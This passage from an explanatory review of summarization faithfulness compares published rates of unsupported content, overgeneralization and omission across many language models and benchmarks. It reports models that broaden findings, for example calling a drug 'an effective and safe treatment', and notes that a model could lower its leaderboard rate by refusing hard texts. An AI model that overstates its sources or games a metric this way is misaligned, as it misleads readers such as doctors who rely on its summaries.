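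For this reason, nobody can yet measure the shift from older to recent models. FRANK has no separate category for errors of certainty. It counts a lost "may" as a wrong circumstance, along with wrong dates and places, so some of the "new" errors may have been present in 2021 under another name. The subtle kinds are probably also undercounted today, because a single label for a whole summary can hide one unfaithful sentence among several faithful ones. *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence. When an annotator reviewed a sample of the flagged sentences, 61 of 78 were unfaithful.

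### Overgeneralization

Overgeneralization is the kind of lost qualification that researchers have studied most closely. A summary overgeneralizes when it applies a finding more widely than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three signs of this:

- **Generics:** statements about a whole category with no "many" or "75%", such as "parental warmth is protective".
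- **Present tense:** "the drug reduces attacks", when the source reports only that it did so in the trial.
- **Recommendations:** "doctors should consider the drug", when the source only describes a result.

They call a conclusion generalized if it has any of these features and restricted if it has none. A past-tense result about the people in a trial does not entail a present-tense claim about patients in general, so a summary that turns a restricted conclusion into a generalized one also fails the entailment test.

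The study used 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, plus 100 full articles on clinical studies. Ten models produced 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of them from abstracts. Some prompts asked only for a summary, some asked the model to work step by step, and some told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Two experts classified the texts. A third person, who did not know where each text came from, classified 100 of them and agreed closely with them (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95).

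The medical abstracts give the clearest comparison, because only 20 of the 100 originals had a generalized conclusion. In the other journals, 88 of 100 did, so the models had few conclusions left to broaden. The table gives the number of generalized texts out of 100, and a dash means no result for that prompt.

| Medical abstracts and their summaries | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
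|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

One of the medical abstracts reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety.

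The opposite error was rare. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 3.

Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. The odds are the number of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the number without one.

Newer models generally did worse than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. The two LLaMA models make the fairest comparison, since the researchers ran both in the same way and at the same randomness setting. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. This recommendation is a little generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the count from 20 to 40 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064).

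Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries of the same 100 studies that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

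Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this odds ratio of 4.85 as "five times more likely", much as the paper does, but odds are different from probabilities. If half of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 83% of the models' summaries had one, which is 1.7 times the experts' rate. The experts were also specialists writing for other specialists. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate, so their summaries might be closer to the models'.

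Another objection is that the method classifies grammar. It counts "does not significantly increase" as broader than "did not significantly increase", a change of tense that few readers would find misleading. The dulaglutide summary is a much more serious case, but the method counts the two equally. The study therefore shows that models routinely broaden conclusions, but not how often this would mislead a doctor.

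### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated this study on 2026 models. In the nearest follow-up, Belem and colleagues measured how certain a text sounds instead of how widely it applies. They had models rewrite 397 scientific findings as newspaper sentences, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain. People agree poorly on such questions (an alpha of about 0.25), but GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

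Claude Opus 4.7 changed the level of certainty in 56% of the sentences and raised it in 32%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 70% and 50%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% but raised it in only 15%, so it weakened claims more often than it strengthened them. Human-written news sentences about the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, though their writers worked under different conditions.

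Newspaper style accounts for some of these changes. In a test that included summarizing 500 whole abstracts, smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, raising it at least three times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues regard this as initial evidence because they have not fully checked their whole-document method against human judgment.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion at that setting. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a general request for accuracy had the opposite effect. Belem and colleagues added an explicit instruction to preserve certainty to two more general ones. Increases and decreases in certainty were then roughly balanced, but about 40% of the sentences still changed in certainty.

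*Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret generics differently. A model that interprets a generic more broadly than its author intended could state the broader claim in its summary.

### Omission

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. A summary of the asthma trial might read, "In a trial of 120 adults with mild asthma, those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks." The source supports every word, and the sentence keeps the qualifications that an overgeneralized version would lose. But it omits the two people who withdrew because of headaches. A reader will probably assume that the trial reported no problems, and a patient prone to headaches would want to know about those withdrawals.

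This is an omission, the absence of something important, and it needs a different test from inconsistency. A checker can find unsupported claims by looking for each of the summary's claims in the source, but finding omissions requires judging what the summary should have included from the source, which depends on the reader. Two withdrawals out of 120 may not matter in a one-line news item, but they do matter to someone deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

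Some researchers use one term for both. Lamsiyah and colleagues define a faithful summary as one that the source supports "without adding, omitting, or contradicting information". Taken literally, this would make every summary unfaithful, since a summary has to omit most of its source. Williams scores the two separately, with one score for unsupported claims and others for missing outcomes, the reporting of risks, and selective emphasis on good results. The sentence about the asthma trial would get full marks on the first score but lose marks elsewhere for not mentioning the headaches. The 51 trial summaries scored much better on selective reporting than on unsupported claims, with averages of 2.71 and 1.55.

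Leaving out a few words can also produce a false claim. If a summarizer shortens "adults with mild asthma" to "people with asthma" and writes that a drug helps them, the source doesn't support the claim, because the missing words limited who it covered. This is an overgeneralization and counts as factual inconsistency. Cutting "over 12 weeks" from "Those given the drug had fewer attacks over 12 weeks" is at most an omission, because the source still supports what remains.

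## How often summaries contain unsupported content

Published rates of unsupported content range from under 1% to nearly 80%. Models differ, but much of this spread comes from which source documents researchers chose, what they counted as one error, and who judged the summaries.

### What a rate counts

A claim-level rate is the share of summary claims that the source does not support. A summary-level rate is the share of summaries with at least one such claim. The summary-level rate is usually much higher, because each additional claim in a summary is another chance for an error.

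Suppose that 1% of claims are unsupported and every summary makes 20 claims. If the errors are independent, so that one error makes another no more or less likely, the chance that all 20 claims are supported is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 0.82. The other 18% of summaries contain an error. For a claim-level rate p and n claims per summary, the formula is:

summary-level rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

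| Unsupported claims | Summaries with an error: 5 claims each | 20 claims each | 50 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

For only 1% of 20-claim summaries to contain an error, no more than about one claim in 2,000 could be unsupported.

Errors are not always independent. One hundred summaries of 20 claims each contain 2,000 claims, of which 20 are unsupported at a rate of 1%. The share of faulty summaries can then range from 1%, if all 20 errors fall in the same summary, to 20%, if each falls in a different one. The formula gives a figure near the top of this range, so it overstates the share of faulty summaries when errors cluster.

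*TofuEval*, a study of dialogue summaries, reports error rates for both sentences and whole summaries. Professional linguists judged 3,966 sentences in 1,479 summaries, or about 2.7 sentences per summary. Each summary covered one topic from a broadcast interview or city council meeting of 800 to 1,200 words. On the main topics of the interviews, 8.8% of the sentences by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo contained an error, as did 22.2% of its summaries. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, about 22% of summaries would contain one. For the council meetings, 4.4% of sentences and 10.9% of summaries contained an error, and the same calculation predicts 11% of summaries.

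The formula is less accurate for topics that the speakers barely discussed. Across the five models that *TofuEval* covers, 27.8% of the summary sentences on such topics in the interviews had errors. If errors were independent, about 57% of the summaries would contain at least one, but the linguists found errors in 46%. This is probably because a model with almost nothing to summarize invents several sentences in a row, so many errors fall in the same summary.

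A sentence can contain several claims, so sentence-level error rates usually lie between claim-level and summary-level rates. None of these rates measures how serious an error is. In a summary-level rate, for example, a summary that gets a date slightly wrong counts the same as one that reverses the result of a trial.

### The 2020 study of XSum

The best-known high rates of unsupported content come from Maynez and colleagues. They randomly selected 500 articles from the XSum test set of BBC news and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one reference summary by the journalist, for a total of 2,500. They excluded a fifth model because its ROUGE scores were poor.

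Three annotators marked unsupported words as intrinsic or extrinsic, and a summary counted as unfaithful only if all three marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the model summaries with unsupported content were nevertheless true. The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. A summary can have both intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

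| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Any unsupported content | Faithful or confirmed true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

Some later papers attribute a rate of 30% to this study, but its lowest rate for any model is 73.1%.

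The unanimity rule lowers these rates. About 1,530 of the 2,000 model summaries met the rule, but 1,869 (93%) went on to the second round, apparently because at least one annotator had marked something in them. Pagnoni and colleagues, who required only a majority and also counted ungrammatical sentences, found errors in 96.9% of the pointer-generator's XSum summaries, compared with 75.3% under the unanimity rule.

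A summary-level rate also does not measure how much of each summary is wrong. The pointer-generator had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic errors than BertS2S, but the annotators marked 30% more words in its summaries as extrinsic (12,075 compared with 9,302).

By the same test, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained unsupported content, a higher rate than for two of the four models. The rate is high because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary. Journalists often give a person's full name or the date of an event in that sentence and don't repeat it, so the rest of the article cannot support it. The study presumed that the references were true and did not check them.

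A rate of 73% to 79% therefore does not show that this share of summaries would have misled a reader, or that the models were less faithful than people. The journalists did, however, misrepresent material from the article less than half as often as the models, and what they added was presumably true. Annotators confirmed as true only about 6% of the model summaries with extrinsic errors, and about 10% of those from BertS2S, the best model.

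The last column of the table is therefore a better guide to the risk for readers. For each model, between 65% and 75% of summaries were neither faithful nor confirmed as true. That is still a very poor result, especially since each summary was only one sentence long.

The human baseline is different in XL-Sum, another collection of BBC articles. Its creators reviewed a sample of the English reference summaries and found that 37% contained information that a reader could not infer from the article. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), Gilhuly and Shahzad tested language models and older summarizers on 6,370 XL-Sum articles of 100 to 400 words. All of them produced more consistent summaries than the journalists had. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged consistency and was also one of the summarizers, so the result needs some caution. But it suggests that much of the XSum rate comes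 from training models to imitate BBC opening sentences, not from summarizing BBC news in general.

People make fewer factual errors when they set out to write a summary. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) reports factual errors in about 17% of human summaries of dialogues, compared with 36% to 50% for models of the time. Some of the human errors were typos, which models rarely make. Three models meant to improve on a baseline had error rates about 10 percentage points higher than the baseline, despite better ROUGE scores.

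### Vectara's leaderboard

The most widely cited current rates come from the ranking of language models by Vectara, which also sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported content. The ranking dates from 2023, and its procedure has three steps:

1. A model receives each source text with a fixed instruction to summarize it.
2. Vectara's detector, HHEM, reads the source and the summary and gives the summary a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 counts as unsupported content.
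3. The model's rate is the share of its summaries that fall below 0.5.

This rate is the share of summaries that software judged to contain unsupported content. Refusals to summarize do not count as errors, so a model could lower its rate by declining the hard texts. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, the share of texts that each model did summarize.

Until late 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used a test set of 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/DailyMail, and counted only the 831 that every ranked model had summarized. Each model was prompted as a chat bot that answers questions from data, with the instruction to stick to the passage. In the August 2025 version, five models had unsupported content in less than 1% of their summaries. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B had the lowest rate at 0.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.7%. Vectara's own Mockingbird-2-Echo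 was also among the five, at 0.9%. The rate was 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and 29.9% for the weakest model.

The order at the top of the list depends on a few documents. The leader's rate of 0.6% means five faulty summaries out of 831, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.4%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, in thirteenth place with 1.4%, may therefore be as good as the leader.

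Summary length also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4.1's summaries averaged 107 words, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's averaged 65. If errors were spread evenly over the words, cutting the Claude summaries to 65 words would lower their rate from 4.2% to about 2.6%. That is still well above Gemini's 0.7%, so length explains only part of the difference.

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the test because the leading models' scores had become too close together. The new set has over 7,700 texts of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, including a passage from a processor manual on how the voltages at certain pins determine the order in which a device tries its boot modes. Vectara keeps the texts private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test but also prevents outsiders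 from checking it.

The new, stricter prompt limits the model to the passage and adds: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." It also limits the summary to 20% of the source's length, requires the same tone, and supplies a sentence for the model to return if it cannot summarize the text. Taken literally, the ban on inference is stricter than most definitions of support, which allow a summary to state whatever follows from the source.

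Rates rose sharply on the new set for most of the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%, close to its 2.9% on the old set. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b all exceeded 10%. On the old set, Grok-4 had scored 4.8% and gpt-oss-120b 2.4%.

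The increase coincided with harder texts, a changed prompt and apparently a new version of the detector. The August ranking used version 2.1 of HHEM, while Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a later article on its products, names version 2.3 as the detector. The increase therefore does not show that models got worse, and nobody can tell from the two rankings how much of it each change caused.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result, since high rates are a reason to buy a detector. That does not make the figures wrong, and the same detector judges every model, but the choice of judge affects the rates. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 15.85% for GPT-4o, about ten times its rate on the old leaderboard, using a different judging method that Vectara also helped to develop.

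### Longer and harder sources

On the new set, Vectara found higher rates of unsupported content in summaries of high-complexity texts than of low-complexity ones, and rates generally rose with text length. Vectara used the same prompt and detector for all the texts, so these results are better evidence of how difficulty affects the rate than the comparison of the old and new rankings.

Some of the apparent effect of source length could come simply from longer summaries. The prompt allows a summary of up to 20% of the source, so a longer text leaves room for more claims. Suppose that 1% of claims are unsupported whatever the length of the source. If a short article leads to a summary with 20 claims and a long one to a summary with 100, the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim rises from 18% to 63%. The difference would be smaller if models don't use all the space they are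 allowed.

Claim-level rates avoid the problem, and in the largest recent study they do not rise with length. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had 28 models summarize 1,800 conversations of 128 to 32,000 tokens. The prompt, "Summarize the above conversation", did not warn against additions. A language model split the 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million claims and checked each one against the conversation.

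The table gives the share of unsupported claims for three of the models, calculated from the study's figures for supported claims.

| Kind of conversation | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 215 | 6.9% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Customer service | 266 | 4.2% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Healthcare | 1,074 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Media interview | 1,683 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
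| Meeting | 10,261 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Screenplay | 12,868 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.6% |

All three models did worst on the shortest conversations and best on meetings, although meetings were nearly 50 times as long. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results for daily life to how open-ended and informal such chats are. Friends leave much unsaid, which a summarizer has to guess, whereas participants in a council meeting or an earnings call tend to spell things out.

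GPT-5's summaries covered about 91% of the key facts in healthcare and customer service conversations, but only 75% in screenplays, which are longer. A model can keep its rate of unsupported claims low by stating fewer difficult facts, so the low rates for long sources may partly reflect omissions. The judge could also have missed errors in the longest texts, where evidence is hardest to find.

On average across all six kinds, 3.6% of GPT-5's claims were unsupported. The summaries in the study contained about 22 claims on average. If GPT-5's summaries do too, and its errors are independent, about 55% of them have at least one unsupported claim. The share would be lower if the errors were concentrated in fewer summaries.

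Book summaries are harder to study because someone has to read the books. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 works of fiction published in 2023 and 2024. Because the books were recent, they and any summaries of them were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens. Each was too long for at least some of the models to process at once, so every model summarized the book in parts and then merged the results.

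GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers labelled each one as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Judging the five summaries of one book took a reader about 11 hours and paid $200.

| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
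| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

In Kim and colleagues' results, how partially supported claims are counted matters more than the choice between some of the models. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary. About 38% of its summaries contain at least one error if only claims labelled unfaithful count, and about 89% do if every claim without full support counts. Both figures are estimates that assume errors are independent, because Kim and colleagues published only claim-level rates.

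Half of the unfaithful claims analyzed required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, a character stirs up tensions with a palace servant, but the reader objected that the scene showed another character being protective and gave no sign of tension. Such a judgment depends on how the reader understands the story, and another reader might disagree.

The main difference from Vectara's old ranking is the position of Claude 3 Opus, which had a rate of 10.1% there. The three GPT models did much better, at 1.7% to 1.9%, and of these five models only Mixtral did worse, at 20.1%. On books, Claude was the most faithful of the five by a wide margin. It had the advantage of reading up to 180,000 tokens at a time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo read pieces of 2,048. But GPT-4 Turbo read up to 100,000 at a time and did no better than GPT-4, which also read 2,048-token pieces. A low rate on short news articles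 is therefore poor evidence that a model will summarize a novel faithfully.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long intermediate text before they answer. This has made them much better at mathematics and programming, so their high rates of unsupported content on Vectara's new set surprised many people. But comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in size and generation. Zhou and colleagues even class Flash-Lite as a small reasoning model.

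Comparing closely related models is a better test, so the table compares versions with little or no reasoning to versions with more. The results in the middle column come from Vectara's old set and are measured by summary, while those in the last column come from Zhou and colleagues and are measured by claim.

| Less reasoning → more reasoning | Faulty summaries | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
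| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% | 3.8% → 4.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct → Thinking | – | 4.7% → 6.1% |
| GLM-4.6, Instruct → Thinking | – | 4.5% → 4.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard → thinking | 4.4% → 4.5% | – |
| o4-mini, low → high setting | 6.8% → 5.1% | – |
| GPT-5, minimal → high setting | 4.9% → 1.4% | – |

DeepSeek-R1 is the most commonly cited example of a reasoning model producing more unsupported content than its non-reasoning counterpart, and also the most extreme. The gap disappeared in later versions of the two models, which scored 8.0% without reasoning and 7.7% with it on the same leaderboard. For GPT-5, more reasoning was associated with a much lower rate of unsupported content.

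Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the risk of unsupported content, but their figures show only that it did not help and sometimes did slight harm. The increase in unsupported claims for DeepSeek was statistically significant but only half a percentage point, and GPT-5 was no different from GPT-4o. Reasoning also improved coverage, with DeepSeek-R1's summaries including 71.7% of the key facts, compared with 60.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Many readers would accept an extra half point of unsupported claims for that improvement.

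*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) compared eight prompting methods and three reasoning models across eight datasets. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step improved the quality of its summaries but made them less faithful. Models with built-in reasoning generally produced more faithful but lower-quality summaries, although very long reasoning led them to fill gaps in the source with invented material. A high rate of unsupported content in one reasoning model is therefore a reason to check that model rather than avoid all reasoning models.

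### Which figures can be compared

Reported error rates for GPT-5 vary widely. On Vectara's old set, 1.4% of its summaries were faulty at the high setting, and on the new set more than 10% were. Zhou and colleagues found 3.6% of GPT-5's claims unsupported, and Ding and colleagues found about 6% of its sentences unfaithful. These figures do not contradict each other, because the evaluations measured different things in different texts.

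| Study | Year | Source and length | Unit | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | 2020 | BBC articles, a few hundred words | Summary (one sentence) | Three annotators, unanimous | 73–79% |
| *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* | 2022 | Short dialogues | Summary | People | 36–50% |
| *TofuEval*, GPT-3.5-Turbo on main topics | 2024 | Interviews and meetings, 800–1,200 words | Sentence | Linguists | 4–9% |
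| The same summaries | 2024 | The same | Summary | Linguists | 11–22% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2024 | Books, about 121,000 tokens | Claim, including partial support and unverifiable | Readers of the book | 9–31% |
| Vectara, old set | August 2025 | Short documents, mostly news | Summary | Software | 0.6–30% |
| Vectara, new set | November 2025 | Mixed texts, up to 32,000 tokens | Summary | Software | 3.3% (best), 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
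| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5 | 2026 | Conversations, 128–32,000 tokens | Claim | Language model | 3.6% |

Comparisons within a row are generally sound because the models had the same sources and the same judge. They are weaker when the models' results differ by only a handful of documents, as at the top of Vectara's old list, or when the models received the source in different ways, as with the books. Human and model summaries are also comparable if the same people judged both by the same rule, as in the 2020 study.

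Most comparisons between rows are unsound. The 79% error rate from 2020 comes from models that had learned to imitate BBC opening sentences, while the 3.3% rate from 2025 comes from models told to add nothing, so the difference does not show that error rates fell. The figures of 0.6% and 3.3% from 2025 do not show a rise during that year either. GPT-5's claim-level rate of 3.6% is not better than a summary-level rate of 10%, and by the formula above it may well be worse.

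The models in this table are also no longer new. The study by Zhou and colleagues appeared in June 2026, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025. Human judgments are older still, because having people read sources and summaries is slow and expensive. The book study alone cost $5,200 for five models. Newer models may well do better, but a later release date is not enough to assume so, since Gemini 3 Pro had four times the error rate of an older and much smaller model from the same company.

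## Why models add unsupported content and what reduces it

Models add unsupported content for several reasons, and using a newer or more capable model does not remove all of them. Some come from the training examples and from how training scores the model's output. Others arise later, when the model's own knowledge, the length of the summary or a long chain of reasoning leads it to depart from the source. Researchers have tried remedies for each cause, mostly with modest gains.

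### References that go beyond the source

A model trained on reference summaries that contain unsupported details also learns to add such details. Suppose the references for many asthma trials mention an "inhaled drug" where the source has only "the drug". The model can match these references only by learning that summaries of asthma trials tend to include the word "inhaled". It may then write "inhaled" when summarizing an asthma trial that tested tablets.

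This is common in XSum, where Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in about three-quarters of the reference summaries. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) provides more direct evidence by comparing the words a summarizer predicts with and without the article. In some places the predictions matched, so the article had made little difference. The word pairs in these places were much more common in XSum's training summaries than in CNN/DailyMail's.

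Imitation explains only part of the problem, since the XSum models misrepresented material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists whose summaries they were trained to imitate. Maynez and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor understanding of the document as a whole. BertS2S, the only one of the four models pretrained on general text, made the fewest such errors.

The obvious remedy is to remove or correct the bad references. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, tested two methods with BART on Gigaword headlines. Loss truncation drops the training examples whose references the model predicts worst, because a reference that brings in outside facts is hard to predict. The second method keeps every example but does not train on the words that a detector called DAE flags as unsupported. Three online workers judged each model's summaries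 of 200 articles. On average, 83.3% of workers rated a summary from the ordinary model faithful, compared with 87.2% for loss truncation and 86.3% for DAE. Loss truncation may also discard good references, since a reference can be hard to predict because it is unusually well written.

Bad reference summaries affect general language models less because these models do not learn to summarize from one dataset alone. This fits their good results on BBC articles in Gilhuly and Shahzad's test.

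### A training objective that ignores support

Perfect references would still leave a problem with the training objective, which is to lower the average penalty per word. For a reference of n words, this is:

penalty = −(1/n) × [log P(word 1 | source) + log P(word 2 | word 1, source) + … + log P(word n | words 1 to n−1, source)]

The model may use the source to predict each word, but no term in the training loss measures whether the source supports what the model would write. Suppose the next word in the reference is "mild" and two models both give it a probability of 0.70. One puts the remaining 0.30 on "slight" and the other on "severe". Both receive the same penalty of 0.36, even though "severe" would misreport the trial and "slight" would only change the wording.

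If the reference summary contains an unsupported word, the formula penalizes a model for giving that word a low probability. When the reference has "inhaled", for example, a model that gives this word a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.61, while one that gives it 0.50 has a loss of only 0.69.

One remedy is to change the training reward. Cao, Dong and Cheung built a classifier that compares how probable a name, date or number is with and without the source. If the source hardly raises the probability, the item is more likely to be false. Training then gave a negative reward to any item in a reference summary that the classifier labeled false, and gave every other word a reward equal to the probability that an ordinarily trained model assigned it. The resulting summaries were significantly more factual and no less abstractive. However, this reward penalizes only items labeled false, so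 a correct title for Mr Juncker would go unpunished even if the source did not mention it.

Another remedy leaves the model unchanged and chooses among several summaries. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of sentences to estimate whether one text entails another. For each of 500 XSum articles, they took summaries from four models and used the classifier to select the one the article was most likely to entail. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S, the best single model. The share that were faithful or confirmed as true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three models scored much lower on ROUGE. Training the classifier further on human labels recovered about half of the drop and left the faithful share almost unchanged, at 31.7%.

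More than two-thirds of the selected summaries were still unfaithful. Selection fails when every candidate is unfaithful or when the classifier ranks an unfaithful candidate above a faithful one.

### Separating faithfulness from copying

A summary that copies more from its source has fewer opportunities for factual errors. Any change that makes a model copy more can therefore make it look more faithful, even if the model is no better at expressing the content in new words.

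Pruning is meant to make a model less expensive to run by deleting some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that models with half their weights removed added less unsupported content than the originals. The likely reason is that the pruned models' summaries shared more of the source's wording, since deleting weights is unlikely to improve a model's writing.

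To separate the two effects, Ladhak and colleagues measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. They sorted Gigaword's training examples into four groups by the coverage of the reference summaries and trained a separate BART model on each group, without adding any method to improve faithfulness.

| Training examples | Coverage of the model's summaries | Judged faithful |
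|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four results form a curve that shows how faithful a model becomes through copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues define any other system's effective faithfulness as the difference between its faithfulness and that of the point on the curve with the same coverage. The expected figures in the next table are interpolated linearly between the four points.

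| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected at this coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Neither loss truncation nor DAE did better than a model that copied as much. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying. The Gigaword figures do not fully support this conclusion. The slope of the curve implies that the extra copying under loss truncation should have added less than one point, but the method gained almost four over ordinary BART. With only 200 articles, differences of two or three points could also be due to chance.

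From the summaries produced by the four models in the first table, the selector chooses the least copied one that a detector accepts as faithful. Its summaries copied much less than ordinary BART's and were about as faithful. When human judgments replaced the detector, 98.0% of the chosen summaries were faithful, at a similar coverage of 63.6%. The four models had therefore nearly always produced at least one faithful summary, often in fairly new wording, and the selector was limited by the detector's ability to identify it.

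Copying is a reasonable remedy where new wording has little value, as in a summary of a contract. Ladhak and colleagues note that a more extractive system would be enough if faithfulness were the only goal. But Zhang, Wan and Bansal showed that even a fully copied summary can mislead.

### Knowledge that contradicts the source

Language models can replace the source's content with facts and associations they learned in training. *AdvSumm* (2025) examines one case, in which a summarizer gives people a nationality based on their names. Its remedy, a form of adversarial training, made this much less common for Asian countries but slightly more common for a few pairs of countries, such as Great Britain and Japan.

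Researchers study this problem by giving models texts that contradict what the models learned in training. Whether models follow a text depends on how that text presents the false claim. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage with another name, and models kept to the answer they had learned in 47% of cases. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that gave evidence for the false answer, and models followed the passage in 96% of cases. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also finds that models almost always follow a coherent paragraph that contradicts what they learned. Most real documents are closer to the fluent passages, though a single surprising figure in an ordinary report is more like a swapped name.

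When recent models only have to restate a text, they seldom change its facts, even when those facts are false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested this with true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects, false versions that swapped in other real names, dates and places, and fictional versions that used invented ones. Nine open models turned 2,847 small sets of facts into sentences in four languages. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each result from 1 to 5, mainly for faithfulness to the input. The average was 4.49 for true facts, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for false ones.

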